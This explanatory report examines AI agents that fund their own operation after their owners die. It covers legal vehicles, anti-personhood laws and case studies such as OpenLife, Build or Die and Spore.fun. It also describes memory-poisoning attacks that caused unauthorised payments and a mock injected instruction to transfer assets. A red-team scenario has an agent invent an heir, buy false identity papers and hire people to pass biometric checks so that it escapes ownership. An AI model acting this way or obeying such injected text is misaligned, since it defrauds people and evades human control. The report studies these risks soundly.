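Manipulation is hard to detect because the agent's signature is genuine. Allen and colleagues cite experiments by Patlan and colleagues showing that small changes to an agent's stored memories could lead it to make unauthorised payments. The agents were built with ElizaOS, a framework whose agents manage large amounts of cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong report a milder case, in which internet trolls repeated an insult until it filled a Spore.fun agent's memory and the agent began to echo it. The TEE did not prevent this because the agent was running its proper code on text that strangers had sent it.

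When Coinbase launched a tool to give any agent a wallet, White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling agents that the best investment available was to transfer all their assets to White.

Even if an agent's keys and machine are working, a stablecoin issuer can stop it by freezing its coins. Allen and colleagues note that Circle, which issues USDC, and its rival Tether can freeze coins in response to sanctions requests, and have done so. Since agents make almost all their payments in USDC, a freeze by Circle could leave an agent unable to buy anything. A reserve in a second stablecoin would help only if the agent's providers accepted it or the agent could exchange it for one they accept.

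Providers might also drop x402 if few real customers use it. Visa puts x402's adjusted volume at about $15 million in 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counts about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements, but finds that most of this volume didn't come from agents and that much of it wasn't commerce. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that payment counts can't measure adoption, because interested parties can manufacture payments.

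Even if providers keep using x402, an old agent may become unable to pay them. According to its announcement, version 2 of x402 renames the parts of a web request that carry payment data and removes the old names. A server that supports only version 2 may not recognise a payment from version 1 software. The agent would then need an update before it could buy anything from that server, however much money it had.

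## Who answers for the money and the program afterwards

If an agent needs an update after its funder dies, somebody must have the authority to order the work and pay for it. A program with the keys to a wallet controls the coins, but it has no rights or duties of its own under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The money has to belong to a person or to an entity that the law treats as a person, such as a company.

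Suppose the woman who recorded her local dialect leaves $100,000 for an agent that answers visitors' questions about it. The agent costs $3,650 a year, the same as the hourly agent priced earlier.

### Trustees

A funder could leave money to trustees, who become its legal owners but must use it as she directed, for the benefit of people she chose. A software agent can't be a beneficiary, but she could name her grandchildren and have the trustees pay for the agent on their behalf. The trustees could change providers, hire a programmer or, if her instructions allow it, switch the agent off. If the trustees wasted the money, the grandchildren could ask a court to replace them. In England, once all the grandchildren were adults and nobody else had a claim on the money, they could agree to end the trust and divide the money, even against her wishes.

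Family trusts usually can't last forever. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift is valid only if its final owners are certain to be known within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. If that person was a newborn grandchild who lived to 90, the limit would be 111 years. Hu and Long trace the rule to a fear that the dead would govern indefinitely. England now sets a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts, and many US states have lengthened the period or abolished the rule.

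Trustees also cost money. If they charged 1% of the fund a year, a 4% return would fall to 3%, or $3,000 in the first year. That is $650 less than the agent costs, so the fund would run out after about 56 years instead of lasting indefinitely.

Hu and Long point out that a trust or a will relies on the living to obey the dead. Franz Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused. But they also see this discretion as an advantage of human trustees, who can adapt old instructions to new circumstances.

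### Purpose trusts and foundations

A purpose trust exists to carry out a task, such as keeping the agent running, and has no human beneficiaries. English and American courts traditionally refused to uphold most of these trusts, because nobody would have the right to complain if the trustees kept the money. They made an exception for the upkeep of graves, which is close to Zittrain's comparison of an endowed program to a cemetery plot.

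The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, allows purpose trusts but suggests a limit of 21 years. A person chosen by the funder or a court can sue the trustees. If prices stay flat and the money earns 3% a year, the dialect agent needs about $58,000 up front to run for 21 years and about $125,000 to run forever. Her $100,000 would more than cover the 21-year trust but would not be enough for a perpetual one.

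Under the same model law, a court can decide that a purpose trust holds more than it needs, and the surplus normally goes to the funder's heirs. If the agent's costs were falling by 35% a year, about $10,400 would be enough to run it indefinitely, so her heirs would have a good case for claiming most of the fund.

If the agent taught the dialect to the public for free, she might be able to set up a charitable trust, which can last forever. A public official, usually the state's attorney general, can take the trustees to court. A court can also redirect the money to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible, for instance because nobody sells a model that can run the agent.

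A foundation is an organisation with its own money and a board but no shareholders. Board members can choose their successors, so the foundation can outlast everyone who knew the funder. The board can stop the spending, and a later board may decide it has better uses for the money than a dialect agent. In the United States, most private foundations must spend about 5% of their investments on charitable purposes each year, so a fund with a 4% return would shrink even if the agent needed less.

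### A company without members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed a legal form that needs no trustee or board. It is based on the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, are not normally responsible for its debts. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) argues that an LLC gives software a very close substitute for legal personhood, though most lawyers would deny that software can buy a house.

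In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out the method in four steps. The founder creates an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the software determines the company's actions, transfers the machines and software rights to the company, and then resigns. The company can still own property and sign contracts, but no person inside it can stop the spending.

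Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern noticed that the law doesn't list this among the rules that an operating agreement can't change, so a founder could apparently waive it and the company could last forever. Creditors could still sue the company, and the state could seek to dissolve it. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

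Bayern also suggests conditions that a state could set for allowing such companies. Each company would have to pay a yearly fee, provide a digital address for legal papers and obey court judgments. The fee would be one more bill to pay after the founder has gone, and a company with plenty of money might still lose its legal status because its software couldn't use the state's new payment form.

The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not accept a company without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute allows an LLC to continue for a time with no members, so the definition can't settle the question. If courts sided with Scherer, a founder could set up two companies that own each other, or recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against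 every change. These options suggest that a ban would be easy to evade, but they are weak evidence that a judge who discovered such a workaround would tolerate it.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the method works but considers it dangerous. LoPucki argues that software in control of a company would have its greatest advantage in crime, because it is hard to catch and impossible to punish. The company would also hide that no human is in charge. Most US states register companies without finding out who controls them, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if one state bans the arrangement.

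Someone harmed by the dialect agent would probably still find it easier to sue a company than to recover money from a wallet with no known owner. That advantage disappears if the software moves its money through layers of other companies, as LoPucki expects criminals' software to do.

### Laws against AI personhood

By September 2026, four US states had passed laws against AI personhood, and legislators had introduced bills in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. Idaho's 2022 law states that AI "shall not be granted personhood". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, along with land, weather and plants. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's law only defines "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Tennessee's law of April 2026 also appears to rely on a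 definition. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, summarises it as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

None of these laws appears to stop trustees from paying for a program. They probably don't apply to a company without members either, because the legal person is the company, not the software. Liebman notes that the Idaho and Utah laws leave corporate personhood intact, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws don't address whether something that isn't a person may run a company.

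The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go much further. Under the bill, an AI system could not own or control property, including digital assets, or serve as a company's manager. Its assets would belong to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. After the funder's death, that could mean the estate, the developer or perhaps the company running the server, and the bill as introduced sets no order of priority among them. A Kentucky bill proposed in September would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

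The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature and too categorical. AI Frontiers argues that a limited legal status might make advanced agents easier to hold to account, since a court could fine an agent or bar it from buying computing. Qu and colleagues consider a status that would let people sue an agent and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. But they warn that full personhood could let the people behind an agent escape blame. They prefer to make the agent's funds open to seizure while keeping those who enabled it or profited from it liable. If the funder is dead and nobody else profits, the agent's own money may be all a victim can claim.

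### A wallet with no legal owner

If the woman had given the agent the keys to a wallet and died, no trustee, board or company would be responsible for the agent. The coins would probably belong to her estate, since the agent can't own them, but her heirs couldn't move them without the keys. Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, but "no address to serve them to".

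| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| An heir | Spend the coins if they find the keys, or ask the server company to close the account | Move the coins with only a will or a death certificate |
| A court | Give orders to a known person or company, and hold a designer liable for damage | Reverse a payment on the blockchain by itself |
| A server provider | Switch off its own machines | Stop a copy running elsewhere, or spend coins whose keys are sealed in a TEE |
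| A stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own coins | Freeze another issuer's coins or switch off the program |

Bayern considered what a court could do about harmful software with no legal owner. It could hold the designer liable for negligence, along with anyone who knowingly kept a dangerous system running. It could also allow a lawsuit against the software itself and enforce the judgment by breaking into its machine and seizing the keys. Seizing the keys was more realistic in 2014 than it is for an agent that keeps them inside a TEE. The claim against the designer also weakens with time. If the agent harmed someone ten years after the woman's death, her heirs might already have spent the estate that the victim would be claiming against.

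A smart contract is harder to stop than a server. Hu and Fangting recount that halting The DAO in 2016 took a disputed change to the whole network's software. They conclude that governments could only quarantine an ownerless agent, for instance by getting stablecoin issuers to freeze its funds and websites to stop listing it. This is too pessimistic for an agent that runs on a rented server, because the server's operator can still switch it off.

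### Two speculative designs

Two papers from August 2026 describe speculative rules for agents that keep running after their owners die. Both are written partly as technical standards, and neither design controls a real dead person's money.

Hu and Long describe a will that creates an agent. A person drafts the will in a long interview with an AI system and can revise it and rehearse it in a simulation. After witnesses confirm the person's death, the agent takes over the money and memories left to it and follows instructions that nobody can change. If its income falls, it cuts back in stages, from full service to dormancy. Relatives can't overrule it, and a mistake in the will would be permanent unless the person had decided in advance that a group of descendants, a court or a community vote could end the agent.

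The interviews are real, although the wills never take effect. Hu and Long report four early observations, some of them based on a single participant:

- One person wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones, explaining, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- The participant who hoped for gifts of cryptocurrency at Qingming also wanted the agent to keep the family's calendar of rites and bless the grandchildren each year.
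- For Buddhist participants, an agent that could never stop conflicted with the ideal of letting go. Some still wanted it to keep giving to charity, so that the merit would benefit them in later lives.
- Christian participants wanted the agent to speak about them but never as them. One asked whether its donations could atone for past wrongs after death.

A relative or a charity could carry out most of these wishes, so the interviews are better evidence of what people want done after they die than of any need for an agent that nobody can stop.

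Hu and Fangting have the opposite concern, that nobody will be responsible for the agent. Their fictional standard requires every on-chain agent to have a human owner and a designated heir, who can claim the agent when the owner dies. If no heir claims it, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent becomes common property.

They then looked for ways to break the rule, using AI models to help play both attackers and defenders. An attacker could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the owner's agents. Someone with a dead owner's keys could suppress news of the death and keep collecting the income. An heir or anyone else who stood to gain might have the owner killed. The defenders responded with more witnesses, waiting periods and a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object. These measures bring back the notaries and courts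 that blockchains were meant to replace.

In the last attack, the agent follows the rule but registers an invented person as its heir. It buys false identity papers and hires people to pass the biometric checks on its behalf. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to the invented person, which leaves the agent in control of itself. Agents can also ignore the standard, because compliance is voluntary.

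Some of these attacks resemble existing crimes. People hide deaths to keep collecting pensions, and a life insurance policy can give someone a motive for murder. Police and courts can deal with such cases because a human collects the money, but no human collects it in the last attack.

### End dates, stewards and spending limits

The case for letting software outlast its funder is strongest for archives. Dialect recordings may become more valuable once nobody speaks the dialect, and stored files don't send messages or spend money. A memorial page is similar, unless it starts contacting relatives who never agreed to hear from it. The case is also good for long-term charity, and the law already allows charitable trusts to last forever. But those trusts have living trustees, and a court can change their purpose, so they are not a precedent for an agent that nobody can overrule.

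An agent that trades, hires people or writes to strangers can do harm long after people stop watching it. An end date limits that harm even if nobody notices it. A smart contract that pays the agent monthly could stop on a fixed date and give any remaining money to a chosen charity. The 21 years suggested for purpose trusts would be a reasonable maximum, though a fixed date will also stop some programs that people still use. Zittrain's proposed step limit avoids this by letting a person restart the agent.

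A spending limit in dollars, like a prepaid balance, buys more computing as prices fall. A limit of $10 a day now pays for about 24 wake-ups of the hourly agent. If all its costs fell by 35% a year, the same limit would pay for about 1,800 a day after ten years. A limit on the number of messages or payments would not have this problem.

A named steward can repair the agent, notice harm and decide whether it is still useful. But stewards die too, and Hu and Fangting leave open what happens to an agent that no heir will accept. An institution may outlast a person, although Princeton replaced its pay-once repository after about 14 years.

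A funder could combine a steward with an end date by arranging for the agent's funding to stop unless the steward renews it every two years. If the steward forgot, a useful agent might go offline, but somebody could restart it as long as its files survived. Payments for the recordings should instead continue unless the steward cancels them, because nobody can restore a recording after the last copy is gone.

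## How long self-funded agents have lasted in practice

An agent that earned enough to pay its own bills would not need a large endowment or a steward to renew its funding. Since 2024, several people have tried to run such agents, and some have published the agents' accounts. Where the accounts cover both income and costs, the agents earned only a few cents for every dollar they spent. Two richer projects, Spore.fun and Truth Terminal, got their money from gifts and speculation.

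Qu and colleagues express the break-even condition as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the income an agent can expect over some period, and C is the total of its five running costs over that period, including inference and failed attempts.

Income helps an agent run longer even if it earns less than it spends. An agent with savings S that spends s a day and earns e a day can run for S/(s − e) days, so extra income adds the most time when earnings are already close to spending. The hourly agent priced earlier spends about $10 a day, so $10,000 lasts 1,000 days with no income. Earning 50 cents a day adds only 53 days, earning $5 a day doubles the total, and earning $9 a day extends it to 27 years.

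### Six agents with $600 each

The best-documented test began in Japan in March 2026. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that each received $600 and no assigned task, and that would stop when the money ran out. They used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None earned enough to keep going. On 9 May the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day, and the agents still depended on it in mid-June.

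The first of these agents was sami, whose early balance suggested that it spent about $15 a day. It started on 27 March with 27 days to become self-supporting (sami openlife, 2026, *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget*). At first the software woke it every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and it usually had nothing to do. These wake-ups used 85% of its budget until the researchers made them less frequent (sami openlife, 2026, *Week 1*). At $15 a day, its $600 would have lasted 40 days, running out just before the allowance began.

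The agent tried many ways to earn money. It submitted four pieces of code to a project that offered $375 for them in total, but the project then disappeared from GitHub. It wrote articles for DEV, a site for programmers, for about 30 days before the site banned its account. Zenn, a Japanese site, also suspended it. One marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another had no work for it.

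The agent samiopenlife had only one early success, earning $50 for building a bot in its second week. Around day 79 it put a collection of its essays on sale for $5. In *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars*, it explains that it wanted a sale less for the money than as proof that somebody would pay. A stranger bought a copy on day 85. The agent cost $15 a day to run, so the sale paid for eight hours of operation. Masumori and colleagues call the sale the first income that any of their agents earned outside an assigned task, which suggests that they were involved in the $50 job.

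How much sami spent is less certain. On day 58, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* put the total at $870, or $15 a day. On day 75, samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* put it at about $2,370. Four days later, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* gave the same total, but now with a budget of $30 a day.

These totals are inconsistent, because sami would have had to spend $88 a day to get from $870 to $2,370 in 17 days. The larger total is exactly 79 times $30, so it looks like a daily limit multiplied by a number of days, not a record of bills. Under the terms that Masumori and colleagues describe, the total by day 79 would be at most about $1,100, which is the original $600 plus 33 days of allowance. With either total, sami's income covered 5% of its costs or less.

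The agents also had help that doesn't appear in their budgets. The researchers created accounts for them, repaired failures and made technical changes that the agents asked for. The researchers didn't direct the agents' daily activities, but they could halt any agent.

The researchers stayed involved in the experiment throughout the period their paper covers, and sami needed their allowance as much as the other agents did. By August, a very different version was circulating. In Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, the researchers hand out the money and walk away, five agents go broke, and sami survives as a freelancer. Enterprise DNA warned readers that its only source was a thread on X.

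### Build or Die

Build or Die, a website that was running agents by February 2026, gave each agent a rented machine, a wallet and a web address. The agent's owner paid a deposit, and the site deducted the cost of every wake-up from it. The agent could earn money by selling services over x402. If the deposit reached zero, the owner had 24 hours to add more before the site took the machine back.

The agents were cheap to run. Build or Die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents that had spent the most by April. All were 37 days old, and together they had spent $51.73 on 3,268 wake-ups, or 1.6 cents per wake-up and about 17 cents a day for each agent. If each agent received only the deposit of roughly $15 listed for it, the average agent in this group would have lasted about 12 weeks at that rate.

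But they earned almost nothing. The busiest paid service, which tracked transfers of coins between blockchains, had received 32 calls at one cent each, so it earned at most 32 cents, against $6.96 in costs. It needed about 19 calls a day to break even and got fewer than one. According to Build or Die, many agents earn money, and those that cover their costs "live indefinitely", but the agents that earn money could include some that earn only a few cents.

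Another agent, theking, did slightly better. Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* reports that theking received 49 paid calls from other agents over 26 days and 464 wake-ups. At a cent a call, that is 49 cents, while the wake-ups would have cost about $7.35 at the average rate for the eight agents above. Payments between agents only move money from one agent's wallet to another's, so the owners still cover all of the group's costs unless outsiders buy something.

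Expensive models used up deposits much faster. On the website Product Hunt, Build or Die's founder described an agent that spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another agent, in Build or Die's *paid-apijj*, used Claude Opus 4.6 and had less than a day's money left after six wake-ups.

At the time of the Product Hunt post, 13 of the 23 agents were dead. The agents had started at different times, and some of the survivors may have been only days old, so this 57% share isn't an agent's chance of failing. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* later put the number of dead agents at 66. Its first page lists 20 of them, with dates from February to May 2026. Six are labeled "budget exhausted" and five "user killed". The other nine, which all stopped before April, have no label, probably because the site wasn't recording causes yet.

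Six agents ran out of money, including one that had woken 950 times without attracting a customer. Owners stopped five, one of which had just received its first call.

The platform later went offline. Its home page now reads "Season One is offline" and includes a question to visitors about whether to bring it back, but gives no reason or date for the closure. Any agent that depended on the site's machines would have stopped then, however much it had earned or still had in its deposit.

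### Automaton and other short trials

Automaton is an open-source program by Sigil Wen, who runs the Conway project. In the documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, Wen calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence". An Automaton agent pays for its machine and inference from its own balance. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

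In a February 2026 interview, Wen said that thousands of agents were already running, citing their repeated checks of GitHub for updates (TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). Those checks are reasonable evidence that people had started many copies of the program, but not that any copy earned enough to cover its running costs.

The interview gives better evidence of who was paying. Wen loaded server credit $1,000 at a time, saw agents use it up within minutes, and reached the limit on several personal credit cards. According to the program's documentation, Wen also bought more servers. When asked which ways of earning worked, Wen was vague and said that agents with a profitable method wouldn't advertise it. This could be true, since human traders also keep their methods secret, but it means nobody can check the agents' income.

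In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days, and had $7.61 left. Tiphis names tips for technical articles as the agent's main source of income but gives neither the amount earned nor the starting balance, so it is unclear whether the balance was growing or shrinking.

Smaller trials had similar results. *AI Startup Race Week 1* follows seven agents that each had $100 and 12 weeks to build a business. In the first week they published 591 blog posts, spent $70 between them and earned nothing.

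In March 2026, six agents described their own finances in a draft paper, *Autonomous Agents Under Economic Constraint* (@BuzzMrtiktook, @KrazKlaw and colleagues, 2026). One planned to spend about $8,000 over 77 days but used $1,450 in the first four. At that rate it would have run out in 22 days, so it changed its plans. Another began with £500 and had earned nothing by day 24. It had found 85 possible customers but emailed none of them, because it was waiting for a person to approve the wording. A third had no starting money and offered a service for a cent a call over a free internet connection, which failed 14 times in a week. More reliable hosting required a credit card or an account it couldn't open, so it needed money and a human before it could start earning. The figures come from the agents' own posts, and nobody seems to have audited them.

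### Money from speculators and donors

Spore.fun's agents had far more money than most of these, but they got it by issuing coins rather than by doing work. A team at the computing company Phala launched the experiment on 25 December 2024. Each agent was meant to rent a TEE server with the proceeds from its own coin. According to Hu and Rong, an agent whose coin reached a total market value of $500,000 could create offspring. An agent that failed to get there within a set time, for example 14 days, had to shut itself down and give any remaining money to a common fund.

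The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By 18 May 2025, 144 days after the launch, only the original was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072. That would run the hourly agent for 31 years or the all-day agent for nearly four, though Spore.fun's own spending rate is unknown.

The shutdown rule can't account for all 13 endings. Each new generation needed a parent whose coin had reached $500,000, so at least three of the descendants must have met the target. None of those was running by May, so a high coin price for a few days did not guarantee that an agent would last. They may have run out of money later, or the developers may have used their kill switch.

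Traders influenced the results more than the agents' own actions did. Trading bots bought new agents' coins the moment they appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch software twice to protect later agents. Hu and Rong note that such rescues make it harder to call the experiment a test of unaided survival.

The coin has since lost 99.9% of its peak value. At the peak, a week after the launch, the one billion coins were worth about $81 million in total. By late November 2026 they were worth $61,630, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, which is an eighth of the target that each agent had to reach. Less than seven cents' worth changed hands in a day, so new trading can't be paying for a server. It is unclear whether the original agent is still running on its savings. Any savings it kept in its own coin would have lost 94% of their value since May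 2025.

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on X, probably received much more than it could have spent on inference. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024 as an art project, according to Index.vn. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, enough to cover the hourly agent's bills for nearly 14 years.

Much larger sums followed when people began trading a coin called GOAT. Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal issued the coin, but Stein, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, attributes it to traders who had read the bot's posts. The bot then endorsed it, and soon its wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

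People also sent the bot coins to promote them. CryptoRank reports that the bot held over 500 kinds, worth $43 million on paper, but that selling them would have destroyed most of the projects behind them. Even if only 1% of the paper value was recoverable, that $430,000 would pay to run the all-day agent for almost 15 years.

In hindsight, Truth Terminal easily passed the break-even test. But the test uses expected income, and nobody starting a similar bot could expect a famous investor and a crowd of traders to do the same for it. A human also controlled the wallet, according to CryptoRank, and Ayrey planned a foundation to look after it. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey privately sold one of the largest holdings on paper, on condition that the buyer held the coins responsibly.

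### How the cases ended

| Case | Start and known length | Money and spending | Income | Human help | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | 2024, still active in early 2025 | $50,000 gift, then coins worth $43 million on paper; spending unknown | Gifts and speculation | Ayrey managed the money | None known |
| Spore.fun, original agent | December 2024, at least 144 days | $114,072 in May 2025; spending unknown | Speculation in its coin | Software fixes | Unknown |
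| Spore.fun, 13 descendants | All stopped by May 2025 | Proceeds of their own coins; spending unknown | Speculation in their coins | Software fixes | Rule-based shutdown for some, unclear for at least three |
| sami | March 2026, at least 85 days | $600, then $15 a day; spent about $15 a day | $55 | Accounts, repairs, allowance | Money gone, then rescued by the researchers |
| Build or Die, eight top spenders | 37 days by April 2026 | About $15 each; spent 17 cents a day | 32 cents at most for the busiest | Deposits from owners | Platform closed, unless they stopped earlier |
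| Build or Die, 20 dead agents | Stopped February to May 2026 | Deposits from owners; spending varied | Little or none in the known cases | Owners could add money or stop them | 6 money gone, 5 human decision, 9 unknown |
| Fortune Cat | Early 2026 or later, over 230 hours | $7.61 left; spending unknown | No figure | Servers that Wen paid for | Unknown |

Running out of money is narrowly the most common recorded ending. Owners stopped five of the 11 dead agents with a known cause on Build or Die's first page. A runway calculation would not have predicted those five endings or the closure of the platform. It would also have underestimated how long sami lasted, because the researchers kept it going after its $600 had gone.

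These cases are weak evidence of how an agent would do with nobody looking after it. Every agent had a living person who could pay, make repairs or switch it off, and usually that person did at least one of these. Without help, sami would probably have stopped in May. On the other hand, an agent whose owner had died would not have been at risk of its owner losing interest.

The cases also don't test the long runways calculated earlier. Most lasted less than three months, and none faced a discontinued model or a change of payment system ten years later. Many of the figures come from the agents or from people with something to sell. Unusual agents also attract more attention, so an agent that quietly earned $12 a day might never appear in these accounts.

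### Finishing a job and making a profit

Many of these agents also used models that are no longer the best available. Qu and colleagues judged earning ability partly by the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent they cited scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

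That improvement could turn a loss into a profit on an individual job. Suppose a client pays $100 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, and each attempt costs the agent $20. On average, the agent loses $17.50 per attempt if its chance of success is 2.5%, and makes $21.30 if its chance is 41.3%.

But agents tested on the index are given their projects, while a freelancer has to find them. If each bid costs $1 and one in 20 succeeds, winning a job costs another $20 and the average profit per job falls to $1.30. An agent with $10 a day in other costs would then need nearly eight jobs a day, or more than 150 bids. If clients reject every bid, as they did with sami, the agent's skill makes no difference. Masumori and colleagues found the same weakness in their agents, which were much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding work to keep themselves running.

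A freelancer whose work fell short on nearly six projects out of ten would soon get bad reviews and win a smaller share of later bids. A client who knows that Fable 5.2 can do the job could also give the project directly to the model and pay only for the inference. To earn more than its costs, an agent has to offer something its customers can't easily get from the same model, such as a useful collection of data or a good reputation.

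Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive test measures an agent's income and costs together. They also argue that it would be enough for an agent to make a profit in one narrow field, or only some of the time. As an example, they cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is almost three times the hourly agent's weekly bill, and about ten cents a post. This could be profitable, since writing 2,000 tokens with a mid-priced model costs two cents.

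The method depends on a website that accepts 2,000 posts from one author. DEV, which banned sami, allows two a day, according to Tiphis. At that rate, an agent would need nearly three years to publish them all and would earn 20 cents a day at ten cents a post.
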